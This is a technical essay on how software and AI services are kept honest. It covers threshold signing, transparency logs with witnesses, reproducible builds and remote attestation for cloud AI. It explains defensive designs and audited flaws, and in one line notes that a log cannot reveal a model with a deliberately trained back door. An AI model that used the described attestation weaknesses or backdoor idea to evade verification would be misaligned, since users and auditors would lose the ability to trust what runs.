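TUF does not require projects to split signing power. A status page that Thomson Reuters (2026) generated in June lists a TUF repository in which every role needs one signature from one key, and the same named person signs for both root and targets. The repository still has expiry dates and separate online and offline keys, but one person can approve any file in it.

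Carmakers can use a variant called Uptane, which adds a second repository, the director. The director specifies which software each of a car's computers should install. A full check covers both repositories, so an intruder who controls only one can't get an altered file accepted. Simple components may check only the director's instructions, according to Asokan and colleagues. Splitting the other repository's keys doesn't protect those components.

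### Why protection against altering makes blocking easier

Under a k-of-n rule, an attacker needs k holders to sign an altered release for it to be accepted. To block a release, the attacker must stop n − k + 1 holders from signing, which leaves only k − 1. These two thresholds add up to n + 1, so for a fixed group of holders, raising k by one means an attacker needs one more holder to alter a release and one fewer to block it.

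Suppose each of five holders has a 5 percent chance of being compromised during a year and, separately, a 10 percent chance of being unavailable on the day of a signing. Suppose also that these events are independent. The chance that at least three holders are compromised is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12 percent. The same formula with 0.1 and 0.9 gives a 0.86 percent chance that at least three are unavailable. The rates are invented, but they show how quickly the balance shifts.

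| Rule | Holders needed to alter | Holders needed to block | Chance that enough are compromised | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring every key holder to sign is the best defence against an altered release, but it gives each holder a veto. Absences alone would block about two in five signings, and one person's holiday could delay an urgent security fix. A company might accept these delays for a root key it uses four times a year, but not for weekly updates.

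Only adding holders makes both altering and blocking harder. Under a 5-of-9 rule, either one takes five people. At the same rates, the chance that enough holders are compromised falls to about 0.003 percent, and the chance that too many are absent falls to about 0.09 percent. The organisation then has to find nine trustworthy people, supply them with devices, and replace them when they leave.

A threshold makes a forced signature harder to obtain, but it does not limit every way of compelling users to accept a release. Once k holders have signed, whoever controls automatic updates can install the release on every device without asking the users. Apple could still push people to a new version by withdrawing approval of the old one.

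### Holders who share an employer, a supplier or a tool

The calculation assumed that the holders fail independently. Suppose instead that three of the five work for the same company and use its computers. If the company has a 5 percent chance of an intrusion that compromises all three, the chance of an altered release is 5 percent, not 0.12 percent. The other two holders can't reach the threshold alone. Likewise, if the three are always absent together, the chance of a blocked release is 10 percent. Both figures are the same as for a single key holder. The company could also tell its three employees what to sign.

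Sigstore tried to avoid this concentration. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) describes choosing five keyholders from different companies, industries and regions. But the separation is incomplete. One holder, Bob Callaway, leads a security team at Google, according to Sigstore's *Our foundations of trust*, and Google also hosts the keys for the snapshot and timestamp roles. A court order or an outage at Google could therefore remove one of the five signers and stop the renewals that depend on those hosted keys.

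The holders also share a supplier. In *[root v12] yubikey updates*, a note on GitHub, the Sigstore contributor jku wrote that a flaw probably affected some or all of the YubiKeys used for root signing. The flaw lets an attacker copy certain private keys from the device. The attacker would need the device, its PIN and specialised equipment, so jku thought the keys should be phased out, but not urgently. A thief would still have to reach three people in different places. A flaw that worked over the internet would have removed most of the protection that five separate holders provide.

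Even an unlikely flaw shared by all five keys can outweigh the risk of their being compromised separately. If there is a 1 percent chance that one fault exposes all five, the overall chance that enough keys are compromised rises from 0.12 to about 1.1 percent. Raising the threshold to 4 of 5 or 5 of 5 would still leave it at about 1 percent, because the fault exposes every key. Buying devices from at least three makers, with no more than two from any one, would help more, because a flaw in one maker's devices would then expose too few keys to meet a 3-of-5 threshold.

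Shared software is harder to diversify. If all the holders use the same signing program, an altered version could show each of them one file while signing another. Abu Ishgair and colleagues note more generally that a compromised tool can have wide effects because many steps and projects reuse it. Using two independently written signing programs would reduce this risk, but each would need its own maintenance and security review.

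Replacing faulty keys takes planning too. TUF accepts a new root only if a threshold of the old keys and a threshold of the new keys have signed it. jku warned that Sigstore's signing tool might not handle a change of three or more keys at once, and suggested changing fewer keys than the threshold at a time. A group that discovers a serious flaw in every device may not have time to replace its keys in stages.

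### Holders in several countries and orders to change the verifier

A court is another possible common cause of failure, since it can order every holder within its reach to sign. Volunteers from other countries offer less protection against this if they do not keep the key themselves. Both sites that hold the DNS root key are in the United States, so American authorities could direct an order at the operator and its equipment without reaching any foreign volunteers.

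The location of the key holders matters more with a threshold signature or a multi-signature policy. Suppose a company requires 3 of 5 signatures, with two holders in the United States, two in Germany and one in Japan. A US court could compel the two American holders, but for the third signature it would need help from German or Japanese authorities, or from a holder who agreed voluntarily. Getting that help takes longer and may involve a judge who applies different law. Two cooperating governments could still obtain enough signatures, but if each holder were in a different country, three governments would have to cooperate.

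This protection is weaker if the foreign holders are employees, because a court with authority over their employer can order it to instruct them to sign, and can fine it if they refuse. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American service providers to hand over data they store abroad, although it does not mention signatures. Independent holders with separate employers and no business in the country would be harder to reach, though they may still travel there, have family there, or give in under pressure.

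Dividing the key also makes a government order harder to keep secret. The authorities must tell at least three people what they want, and a holder outside the country may be free to publish the request. A government could avoid telling the outside holders by ordering the company to present the altered release as a routine security fix, which they might then sign willingly. They can guard against this only if they can inspect the source code, build the release themselves and refuse to be hurried, which is difficult when the company says attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

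A government that wants to block a release can forbid the company to publish it, or order app stores and hosting companies not to distribute it. Either is easier than stopping three key holders from signing.

A court might also bypass the holders by ordering the vendor to change the verifier so that devices accept one signature instead of three or trust a new key. Whether this works depends on who must sign updates to the verifier. If a phone accepts a new verifier only with three signatures, the vendor needs the holders' consent to remove the requirement. If the vendor can update the verifier with its own key, it can remove the 3-of-5 rule at any time. The vendor could also build a weaker rule into devices it has not yet sold without the holders' consent.

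No published ruling seems to have settled whether a court may order such a change. In the United States, the government could repeat its 2016 argument that a vendor stays connected to every device that depends on its updates. A vendor that lacked enough signatures could reply that it was unable to comply, an argument Apple could not make. Australia's law would offer another defence, because it forbids systemic weaknesses, and a weaker verifier on every phone of one model looks like one. A replacement verifier for one suspect's phone might fall outside that ban. In Britain, ministers can require notice of changes that would reduce their access to data, so a company might have to tell the Home Office before moving its keys to foreign holders.

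The same gap affects AI services. A company that runs a model on its own servers also controls the program that counts the signatures, so its administrators could disable a 3-of-5 rule without users seeing any difference.

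## Public logs that expose secret signatures

A company that holds its own signing key can sign a special version of an app for one customer. The customer's phone installs it because the signature is valid. Researchers who examine the public release find nothing wrong, because they have a different file. Requiring several people to sign makes such a targeted update harder to produce, but the update stays secret if the signers keep quiet or mistake it for a routine fix.

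A transparency log can remove this secrecy. It is a public list of signed releases, and its operator can add entries but cannot edit old ones unnoticed. The phone accepts a file only if it arrives with a valid signature and proof that the log contains the file's hash. An attacker targeting one customer must therefore first publish the altered file's hash in the log. People or programs monitoring the log can raise an alarm when an entry matches no known release.

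Certificate authorities already publish the website certificates they issue in logs of this kind, under a system called Certificate Transparency. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* credits the system with greatly reducing the number of wrongly issued certificates.

### Inclusion and consistency proofs

A log with a million entries contains at least 32 megabytes of hashes, which is a lot to send with every update, so the operator arranges them in a hash tree, or Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash, the root, remains. The operator signs the root.

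Suppose a log has eight entries and a phone needs to check that entry 3 is among them. The phone can calculate the hash of entry 3 and get three more hashes from the inclusion proof that comes with the update.

| Step | Hash the phone has | Hash from the proof | Result after joining and hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Hash covering entries 3–4 |
| 2 | Entries 3–4 | Entries 1–2 | Hash covering entries 1–4 |
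| 3 | Entries 1–4 | Entries 5–8 | Root |

If the result equals the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with 2^20 entries, or about a million, needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier root. Suppose the log grows from six entries to eight. The operator supplies the hashes covering entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The checker joins and hashes the first two to get the old root. To get the new root, the checker joins and hashes the last two, then does the same with the hash for 1–4 and that result. If the operator had changed entry 3 in the meantime, the hash for entries 1–4 would be different, and no single hash for those entries could produce both roots.

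### Witnesses and split views

A dishonest operator can pass both checks by keeping two trees, an attack called a split view. One tree, which monitors see, contains only the official releases. The other also contains the altered file, and the operator shows it only to the victim's phone. Each tree has a valid signed root and grows consistently, so neither the monitors nor the phone detects anything wrong.

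Phones could detect a split view by comparing roots with other phones or servers, a method called gossip. But an attacker who controls the phone's internet connection can block the comparison, and altered software can disable it once the software is running.

Witnesses solve this problem before the phone installs anything. A witness is an independent party that stores the last root it received, requests a consistency proof from the log, and signs the new root only if the proof is correct. The specification *tlog cosignature* recommends that users of a log require signatures from a quorum (a minimum number) of witnesses. The signatures come with the update, so the phone can check them offline.

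The quorum has to be large enough that any two quorums share at least one honest witness. Suppose a log has ten witnesses, at most three of them dishonest, and phones require seven signatures. Two conflicting roots would need 14 signatures, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both. At least one of those four would be honest and would refuse. With a quorum of five, the operator could show one history to five witnesses and a different history to the other five, and nobody would notice. In general, if f witnesses may be dishonest, a log needs 3f + 1 witnesses and a quorum of 2f + 1.

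Log witnesses check only the tree. As transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* points out, a witness to a firmware log can't tell whether the logged firmware is legitimate. Monitors have to determine that, and the witnesses make sure that monitors and phones see the same log.

### Collective signing with thousands of witnesses

A government might still be able to pressure a group of ten witnesses. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) presents CoSi, a protocol that lets thousands of witnesses sign each release. The witnesses see the release itself, or a log record of it, and can publish what they sign. They can also check that releases follow simple rules, such as using each version number for only one file.

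CoSi combines the witnesses' Schnorr signatures into one. The company that wants the signature arranges the witnesses in a tree, and each witness relays messages between the company and the witnesses further down.

1. **Announcement.** The company announces a new round, and the message spreads down the tree. It can include the release, so that witnesses can start checking it.
2. **Commitment.** Each witness picks a random nonce and calculates the matching public value. It multiplies this by the values from the witnesses below it and passes the product up.
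3. **Challenge.** The company hashes the final product together with the release to get the challenge, and sends it down the tree.
4. **Response.** Each witness uses its nonce, its private key and the challenge to calculate a response. The witnesses add up the responses on the way back, which gives the company one signature.

Each of CoSi's witnesses has a complete key, unlike the holders in a threshold signature. In the toy arithmetic used for FROST, private keys 3 and 4 have the public keys 2^3 = 8 and 2^4 = 16. Multiplying these gives 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. The private key 3 + 4 = 7 also has the public key 13, so the phone can check the combined signature against that single number. Each witness must first prove that it knows its own private key. Otherwise, a dishonest witness could choose a public key that cancels out another witness's and sign in that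 witness's name.

If the second witness is offline, the company restarts the round without it and records its absence in the signature. The phone then checks the signature against 8 instead of 13 and decides whether enough witnesses took part.

Syta and colleagues tested CoSi with up to 33,825 simulated witnesses on 32 computers, with a 200-millisecond round-trip delay between any two witnesses. With 8,192 witnesses, a signature took slightly over two seconds on average and always under three. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses, and a method based on secret sharing became impractical beyond about 32. CoSi's signature is under 100 bytes when nearly everyone signs. With 8,192 witnesses and many absences, it could grow to about 64 + 8,192/8 = 1,088 bytes, which is still tiny compared with a software update.

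The experiment shows that the communication and calculations are manageable, but not that thousands of independent organisations would agree to be witnesses. The two seconds do not include inspecting any software. The company also has to choose the witnesses, because an attacker could otherwise enrol thousands of fake ones.

### What witnesses would change about a coerced update

Syta and colleagues list coerced updates among the dangers CoSi addresses. A government or criminal could force or bribe a company to sign a compromised update for particular users. If phones require witness signatures, the attacker must either control enough witnesses or show them the file. The signing key is then much less valuable to anyone who needs secrecy, even if the witnesses do not understand what they are signing.

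Bryan Ford, one of CoSi's designers, applied this argument to iPhones in a 2016 essay for Princeton CITP, *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*. If the government secretly ordered Apple to sign a weakened copy of iOS 11.2.1, the witnesses would see two different files with the same version number, which should alert security companies around the world. If Apple called the weakened copy 11.2.1.1, the witnesses would see a signed version that hardly anyone had received.

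Ford uses the San Bernardino case to show why gossip is not enough. The FBI had the phone and could have kept it offline after installing the altered software, so the phone could never have reported what it was running. A log without witnesses might not have helped either, since the government could have ordered American log operators to sign false entries and keep them secret. Witnesses in several countries would have been harder to control.

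Witnesses would have made little difference to the 2016 order, because it was public from the start. A witness that only records releases could have signed the FBI's file without breaking any rule. The protection matters more for a secret order, which a company might otherwise obey without its customers finding out.

Apple would also have to adapt the idea, because its server signs a separate approval for every phone, and CoSi suits occasional or batched signing better than large numbers of individual signatures. Witnesses could sign each version of iOS once, and the phone could check their signature as well as Apple's approval.

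Witnesses whose signatures are required can block updates by refusing to sign. To limit this power, Syta and colleagues suggest that a phone could require signatures from half the witnesses for any update that installs automatically or while the phone is locked, but few or none if the user unlocks it and starts the update by hand. A locked phone like the one in San Bernardino would get the full protection. The exception would still put ordinary users at risk, because an attacker could trick them into installing a malicious update by hand.

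### Reproducible builds and why they fail for model weights

A log entry identifies a file by its hash but does not reveal what the file does. For open-source programs, reproducible builds can connect the file to source code that people can read. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often differ for trivial reasons, such as the compiler inserting the date or a folder name, and developers have to remove these differences one by one.

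An outsider can then download the source, build the program and compare its hash with the one in the log. A match shows that nobody added code between the published source and the release, as intruders did at SolarWinds. The source itself could still be unsafe, and an infected compiler could produce the same bad file for everyone who uses it. If the company keeps its source secret, only people with access to it can do this check.

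Witnesses could do this work before signing, though a large program may take hours to build. CoSi's designers suggest collecting two signatures, one to show that the witness has seen the file and the other to show that it has checked the file. A witness that runs out of time would give only the first.

The messaging app Signal offers reproducible builds on Android. In the essay *Binaries Under Doormats*, davek, a contributor to Google's logging project, writes that Apple makes such builds impossible for apps on its devices. Debian, which already works on reproducible builds, has considered adding a log. Notes on the Debian Wiki from a 2025 summit suggest that Debian might not need to log every package if it logged each signature on its release files, since this would make misuse of the key detectable.

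Outsiders cannot check the weights of a large AI model in this way, because they can rarely repeat the training and get identical numbers. A developer could log hashes of its data and training code, and an auditor could later check that nobody had replaced those files. But the auditor would still have to trust the developer's claim that those files produced the weights. Compression is easier to check, because anyone with the original weights could repeat it and compare hashes if the compression program always gives the same output.

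A log can still show that a publisher signed a particular set of weights. For models signed through Sigstore, the signature file includes the inclusion proof, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). But the log entry would look normal even if the publisher had deliberately trained a back door into the model.

### Rekor, Google's logs and Sigsum in 2025 and 2026

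A log protects a device automatically only if the device refuses files that are not in it. The main systems differ on this point.

| Log | What it records | Whether the device checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Rekor | Signatures made through Sigstore | Only when someone runs software that verifies Sigstore signatures |
| Google's Pixel and app logs | Google's official system images and apps | No; the owner checks by hand, using a computer |
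| Sigsum | Signed hashes from any developer | Yes, if the developer builds the check into the updater |

Rekor is Sigstore's log. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced the general release of a redesigned version, with a new log valid from 6 October 2025. When a publisher signs a file, Rekor returns an inclusion proof within a few seconds, and the publisher distributes it with the file. Sigstore's verification programs check the proof, but most devices do not run these programs automatically.

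Rekor's protection against split views was still incomplete at that release. Sigstore's *Rekor v2*, which had announced an earlier test version, listed built-in witnessing as a future feature, and the general release announcement promised it "soon". According to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*, Purdue University checks that the log only grows. Its checks could expose an operator that rewrites the history shown to Purdue, but without a witness signature in the proof, a user's computer can't verify that it was shown the same one.

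Google introduced a log of its phones' system images in *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023). The log covers the Pixel 6 and later models, according to Google's developer page of the same name. Google adds entries in a separate process from signing, so a thief with only the signing key could not add an altered image to the log.

To check a Pixel, the owner connects it to a computer and runs a program that compares the phone's reported hash with the log. An altered system could defeat this basic check by reporting the official system's hash. In June, Android Authority's *Here's your most detailed look yet at how Android 17 OS verification* (2026) previewed a more convenient tool that uses a second, trusted device, but the owner still has to start the check.

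Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* states that the company extended logging to its production Android apps released after 1 May 2026 and to parts of the operating system that update separately. Google says that if a newer app has its signature but is missing from the log, it did not intend to release that app, and that any "one-off" version will be detectable. Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks* reports that Google is working on including other companies' apps.

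Davek presents secretly compelled updates as a reason for the expansion and claims that full logging makes covert distribution infeasible. That claim is too strong while phones accept unlogged apps, because someone who can sign a special version for one customer can leave it out of the log. Only a check of that customer's phone could then reveal the attack. The risk of such a check may deter an attacker, but few phone owners are likely to run one.

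Sources also differ on whether the app log has independent witnesses. Davek says it does, but Google's instructions for checking apps describe the connection to a public witness network as planned.

Sigsum, an open-source project, comes closest to the enforced check that Ford wanted. Its early design document assumes that an attacker controls both the signer and the log, and gives the FBI's demand to Apple as an example of what the signer might face. Witnesses check the log at least once a minute and sign a root only if it is less than five minutes old. The developer waits for their signatures, typically up to 10 minutes, and ships the proof with the file. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) explains that verifiers reject any signature that is not publicly logged. Named policies let users select a set of trust rules by name.

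The witness networks were still under construction in 2026. According to transparency.dev in April, a Google team was running witnesses in a test environment and preparing one for production. In June, the independent operator IPng also listed its production witness as unfinished on its *Certificate Transparency* page. A phone maker that wanted to require a large quorum of witnesses would therefore have had to recruit many of them itself.

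### Late alarms, unexplained hashes and secret orders

A log does not stop a phone from installing a harmful file that appears in it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that an attacker who takes over a publisher's account can sign a malicious file and log it as usual. Trail of Bits has therefore improved a monitoring program that notifies developers when a new signature appears in their name. The log gives no protection if nobody reads the alerts. Even a quick alert may come too late, because ransomware attackers may need only a few minutes to lock a company's files.

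Attackers who depend on secrecy have more to lose from a public log. A spy agency may want access to a phone for months, and a log entry could lead researchers to the altered file at any time. A company could also make phones wait a day after a file enters the log before installing it, which would give monitors time to check the file and the company time to revoke a bad release. The wait would also delay urgent security fixes, so the company would need a faster route for them, with stricter approval.

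Log entries can be hard to interpret. Sigsum's log stores a hash but not the file, so monitors have to get the file elsewhere. A company may also have many legitimate versions. In Google's example, Google Play services consists of 11 files on one phone, and the number varies with the phone's configuration. An extra hash among thousands could easily pass for a version made for an unusual phone model. A company could make monitoring much easier by publishing every logged file and treating any hash without a public file as an emergency.

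An attacker could also avoid the log's main protection by giving everyone the same file, with code that behaves normally until it recognises one customer's phone. All the hashes would match, so nothing in the log would look unusual. Ford accepts this limit but argues that the attacker then has to expose the code to researchers everywhere, who may find it even if it takes years. This is a real risk for the attacker, though a smaller one when the change looks like an ordinary programming mistake.

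A court order can cover the log as well as the company. In 2015, Syta and colleagues noted that an attacker could defeat Certificate Transparency by secretly obtaining signatures from one certificate authority and two log servers. Witnesses in several countries make this attack much harder, and phones could require signatures from a minimum number of regions so that one government's witnesses would never be enough. A government could still forbid the company from explaining a strange entry, but it could not easily silence every monitor that had copied the log.

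An order to remove the check from existing phones would also leave a trace. The update that removes it must appear in the log before the phones install it, unless the company can change the verifier another way.

With a quorum of seven out of ten, any four witnesses can block a new release. Releases that already have their proofs would still install, because phones do not need to contact the log or its witnesses again.

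## Attestation of the code and weights behind an AI service

A public log lets a phone check that the file it is about to install is one everybody else can inspect. The user of an AI service installs nothing, because the model and its serving code stay on the company's servers. A log of official releases does not show which release a server is running, just as xAI's published prompts do not show which prompt Grok is using.

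Remote attestation lets a user's device check whether a server is running the published release. Hardware in the server measures the software as it loads, then signs the result. The device compares the measurements with an approved list and sends the user's data only if they match.

### How a server shows what it has loaded

The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) defines three main roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to interact with the machine. When a phone uses an AI service, the server is the attester and the phone is the relying party. The phone can also act as the verifier or rely on another service to do so.

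In a common method, the hardware keeps a running measurement in a register that software cannot overwrite. Before the machine runs its bootloader, the hardware hashes the bootloader, appends that hash to the register's current value, and stores the hash of the result in the register. It does the same for the kernel, the serving program and any other file it measures. The final value depends on every measured file and the order in which they were measured. Anyone with the same files can calculate the value that a machine running them should report.

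*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the security company NCC Group of a WhatsApp service, describes how attestation works on AMD's server processors.

1. The processor measures the software image as it starts a protected virtual machine, a type of trusted execution environment (TEE).
2. The software generates a key pair inside the TEE.
3. A small secure processor on the same chip signs a report that contains the measurement and a hash of the new public key. Its signing key is unique to the chip.
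4. The phone follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key up to AMD's root key, which the app stores as a trust anchor. It then compares the measurement with the approved value.
5. The phone checks that the server is using the public key named in the report, and encrypts its data so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

Without the last check, an operator could send the phone a report from an untampered machine while collecting the data on a different one. The report must also include a nonce from the phone. Otherwise, an attacker who broke into one machine could keep presenting its old report.

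Attestation can protect the model's owner in the same way. In this case, the relying party is a service that holds the decryption key for the weights and gives it only to machines that pass attestation.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute, from request to answer

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI tasks too large for a phone or laptop. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple claims that nobody except the user, "not even" Apple, can access the data sent to the service.

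1. Apple builds and signs a software image for its servers and adds the image's measurements to a public, append-only log. As Willison (2024) notes, Apple promised to publish the image of every production build for researchers.
2. A server starts from the image. Apple says that code signing prevents the server from loading anything unauthorised and ensures that the attestation covers all its code.
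3. The user's phone asks for help with a task. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and a load balancer offers the phone a list of available servers with their public keys, according to the security company IronCore Labs.
4. The phone encrypts the request with a fresh key. It then encrypts that key separately for each server whose attested measurements match a release in the log.
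5. One of those servers decrypts the request and runs the model. If it needs help from other servers, it checks their attestations on the phone's behalf, according to ConductAtlas, which summarises Apple's security guide.
6. The server returns an encrypted answer and keeps no copy of the request.

The fourth step enforces the rule because phones would not encrypt anything to a server running unlogged software, even if an Apple administrator started one. The load balancer can choose which servers to offer but cannot read the requests.

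Researchers can examine the published images with Apple's tools. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that Apple released the source code of some components under a limited-use licence, including those that create and check attestations. For the rest of the code, researchers must work from compiled programs, which takes much longer than reading source code. Apple pays rewards starting at $50,000 for flaws in the service.

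### What Apple can still do

Apple can still block the service by turning off the servers, refusing a country's users or withdrawing a model, and attestation gives users no way to object.

Apple can also change the service by signing and logging a new image that gives different answers, and phones will accept it without their owners' approval. But if the design works, Apple can no longer run a secret version on users' data, because it would first have to log the altered image where researchers could find it.

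A secret government order to copy one person's requests would therefore be hard to carry out on the servers. Apple would have to publish the altered image, and Apple could not easily send the target's requests to a particular machine because the relay hides users' addresses. The image could include code meant to identify the target from the content of a request, but researchers could download the image containing that code.

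Changing the software on a user's phone would be easier than changing the software on Apple's servers. Under a secret order, Apple might sign a version of iOS for one phone that skips the attestation check or copies the request before encrypting it. That version would not appear in the log of server software. Private Cloud Compute limits what Apple can secretly do with its servers, but users still have to trust Apple with the software on their phones.

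In the original design, Apple also makes the server's chips and runs the log, so it could in theory build hardware that signs false measurements. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a later version that runs on Google Cloud, with Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak user data, the software's attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a key stolen from one vendor would not be enough to fake a server. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, to make it harder to substitute another machine.

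Apple keeps complete control of the software on Google's machines, and its devices trust only software that Apple has approved. Google can still cut the power to its data centres, so the move gives another company the ability to block the service, though not to approve releases. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google has a similar service for tasks that need its larger Gemini models. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that nobody but the user can access the data, "including Google". The servers that handle requests run in AMD's TEEs, and the models run on Google's AI chips (TPUs) in a hardened system that administrators cannot log in to.

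The phone relies on Google's own systems to check the servers' measurements. According to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, an NCC Group audit for Google (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), the phone encrypts its request to a public key built into its software. Google stores the private key in a service called Keystore. The front-end server can use that key only with a token from Borg Prime, which manages the tasks on Google's network and which the audit calls "the central gatekeeper". Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation, and other servers in the system rely on similar tokens to recognise each other.

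The arrangement gives strong protection against a rogue administrator, because Borg Prime, Keystore and the TPUs each have their own procedures to stop a single insider from taking them over. But the auditors contradict Google's broader claim. Google as an organisation could make Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified front-end server, which would then send copies of users' data elsewhere.

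Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable. Some hardware has to process the data unencrypted, and whoever builds that hardware could add a way to extract it. Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, is too slow by many orders of magnitude. Splitting the work among several companies so that none of them sees the data is also impractical, because running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the tasks these methods can handle.

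Google could put a back door in the chips it makes, but that does not justify leaving the check to Borg Prime. Hiding a back door in a chip takes years of preparation and affects every machine that uses the chip, whereas issuing a false token takes one decision and could leave no public trace. If phones checked the attestations themselves against a public log, Google would lose this easier option even though it still made the chips.

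Google publishes hashes of its server programs in a ledger before using them, but an outsider cannot confirm that the servers run those programs. At the time of the audit, only Google and people it gave access to its internal systems could check. The instructions for auditors did not explain how to tell whether the signing keys were genuine, and the auditors could not determine whether the log covered all the configuration files that affect security. Google said it would let outside experts inspect the attestations in a later release.

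Private AI Compute also sends requests through relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly, which hide users' IP addresses from Google. This makes it hard to target one person even if Google cheats. The protection fails if Google and a relay company work together, and Anderson and colleagues think a court order is the most likely way for that to happen. An observer inside Google might also match a user to a request by timing, especially when few people are using the service.

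### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them. But a server that summarises unread messages has to read them, so Meta built Private Processing to do this without giving its staff access. Meta (2025) requires that any attempt to change the privacy guarantee either stop the system or become publicly discoverable.

The WhatsApp app checks the server's attestation itself and relies on Cloudflare to determine which measurements to accept. Meta submits the hash of each approved item, Cloudflare signs it with a date, and the app refuses a server without a recent approval. The approvals cover the virtual machine, the program running inside it, the model weights and the system prompts. A secret change to a prompt, like the one that affected Grok, would therefore make the check fail unless somebody got the new prompt approved.

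Outsiders who accept some conditions can examine the virtual machine and program images, but they can see only hashes of the weights and prompts unless they sign a confidentiality agreement. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that Meta's documents used the terminology of append-only logs, although Cloudflare was only signing and publishing a list. They also point out that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta, not WhatsApp's users, so its main incentive to stay independent is the damage its reputation would suffer if it helped Meta cheat.

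| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute | WhatsApp's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the software | Apple | Google | Meta, with a signature from Cloudflare |
| Who publishes the list | Apple, in an append-only log | Google, in a ledger of hashes | Cloudflare |
| Who checks the first server | The user's device | Borg Prime, inside Google | The WhatsApp app |
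| What outsiders can inspect | Server images and some source code | Hashes; the programs only with Google's permission | Virtual machine and program images; weights and prompts only under a confidentiality agreement |
| Outside scrutiny | Researchers, with rewards for flaws | One audit with 11 findings, none rated high | Two audits with 21 and 28 findings, 8 of them rated high |

The services can't be ranked by their number of findings, because the auditors examined different things. For example, NCC Group did not review the AMD platform under Google's service. But the WhatsApp findings show how an attestation can pass while the protection fails. The security company Trail of Bits found all eight of the serious flaws, according to its report *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four problems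 that the auditors found before the launch.

- The server loaded some settings after the hardware had taken the measurement. A malicious Meta employee could have used them to make it run extra code, and the attestation would still have looked correct.
- The measurement left out tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. The software that manages the virtual machines could have supplied false tables and gained access to protected memory.
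- The app believed the server's own statement about which AMD security patches it had. A compromised machine could have claimed to be up to date.
- The attestation contained no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one server could have impersonated it indefinitely from anywhere.

NCC Group found that Cloudflare's approvals originally had no date, so an attacker could have kept using an old image with known flaws. Rollback protection prevents this on phones.

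Meta fixed all of these problems. Trail of Bits raised 28 issues in total, of which Meta resolved 16 completely and 4 partly, and chose to leave 8 minor ones. Trail of Bits concludes that attestation can support private AI services, but only if developers measure every input or treat it as hostile. The audit also found that outsiders could not yet fully reproduce the virtual machine image from source code, which makes it harder to confirm what an approved hash represents.

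The service has grown since the 2025 audits. The certification company AI CERTs reports that on 13 May 2026 Meta launched a private mode in WhatsApp that runs its Muse Spark model in a protected virtual machine. The audited service wrote summaries with Llama 3, a much smaller open-weight model.

### Releasing encrypted weights to attested machines

Attestation can also control where a model runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes three parties with different goals. The model's owner wants to hide the weights, the user wants to hide prompts and answers, and the cloud company wants to show that it can see neither. The same kind of TEE can serve all three, but a system may protect the weights without protecting the user's data, or the reverse.

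To protect the weights, the owner encrypts them before sending them to the data centre. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the encrypted model as inert until it reaches an attested machine. The machine then obtains the key to decrypt it.

1. A small program called a loader starts inside a TEE and generates a key pair.
2. The hardware signs a report containing the loader's measurement and public key.
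3. A keyserver checks the report against its policy.
4. If the report passes, the keyserver encrypts the weights' key to the loader's public key and sends it.
5. The loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chip.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) applies this design to Anthropic's model, Claude. Most of the serving software would stay outside the protected area, where engineers could change it often. The loader would run only programs signed by a build server that confirms several engineers have reviewed the code. Because some AI chips lacked full support for confidential computing, Anthropic would still have to trust its cloud providers to protect the machines and the software that manages them. Anthropic said the work was at an early stage and did not commit to a product.

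Cohere sells a similar service, Model Vault Encrypted, which runs Cohere's models in TEEs that the cloud operator cannot read. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. The essay also claims that a subpoena could not compel a provider to hand over users' queries. That is reasonable for past queries that the provider never kept, but a court might still order the provider to change its software so that it can hand over future ones.

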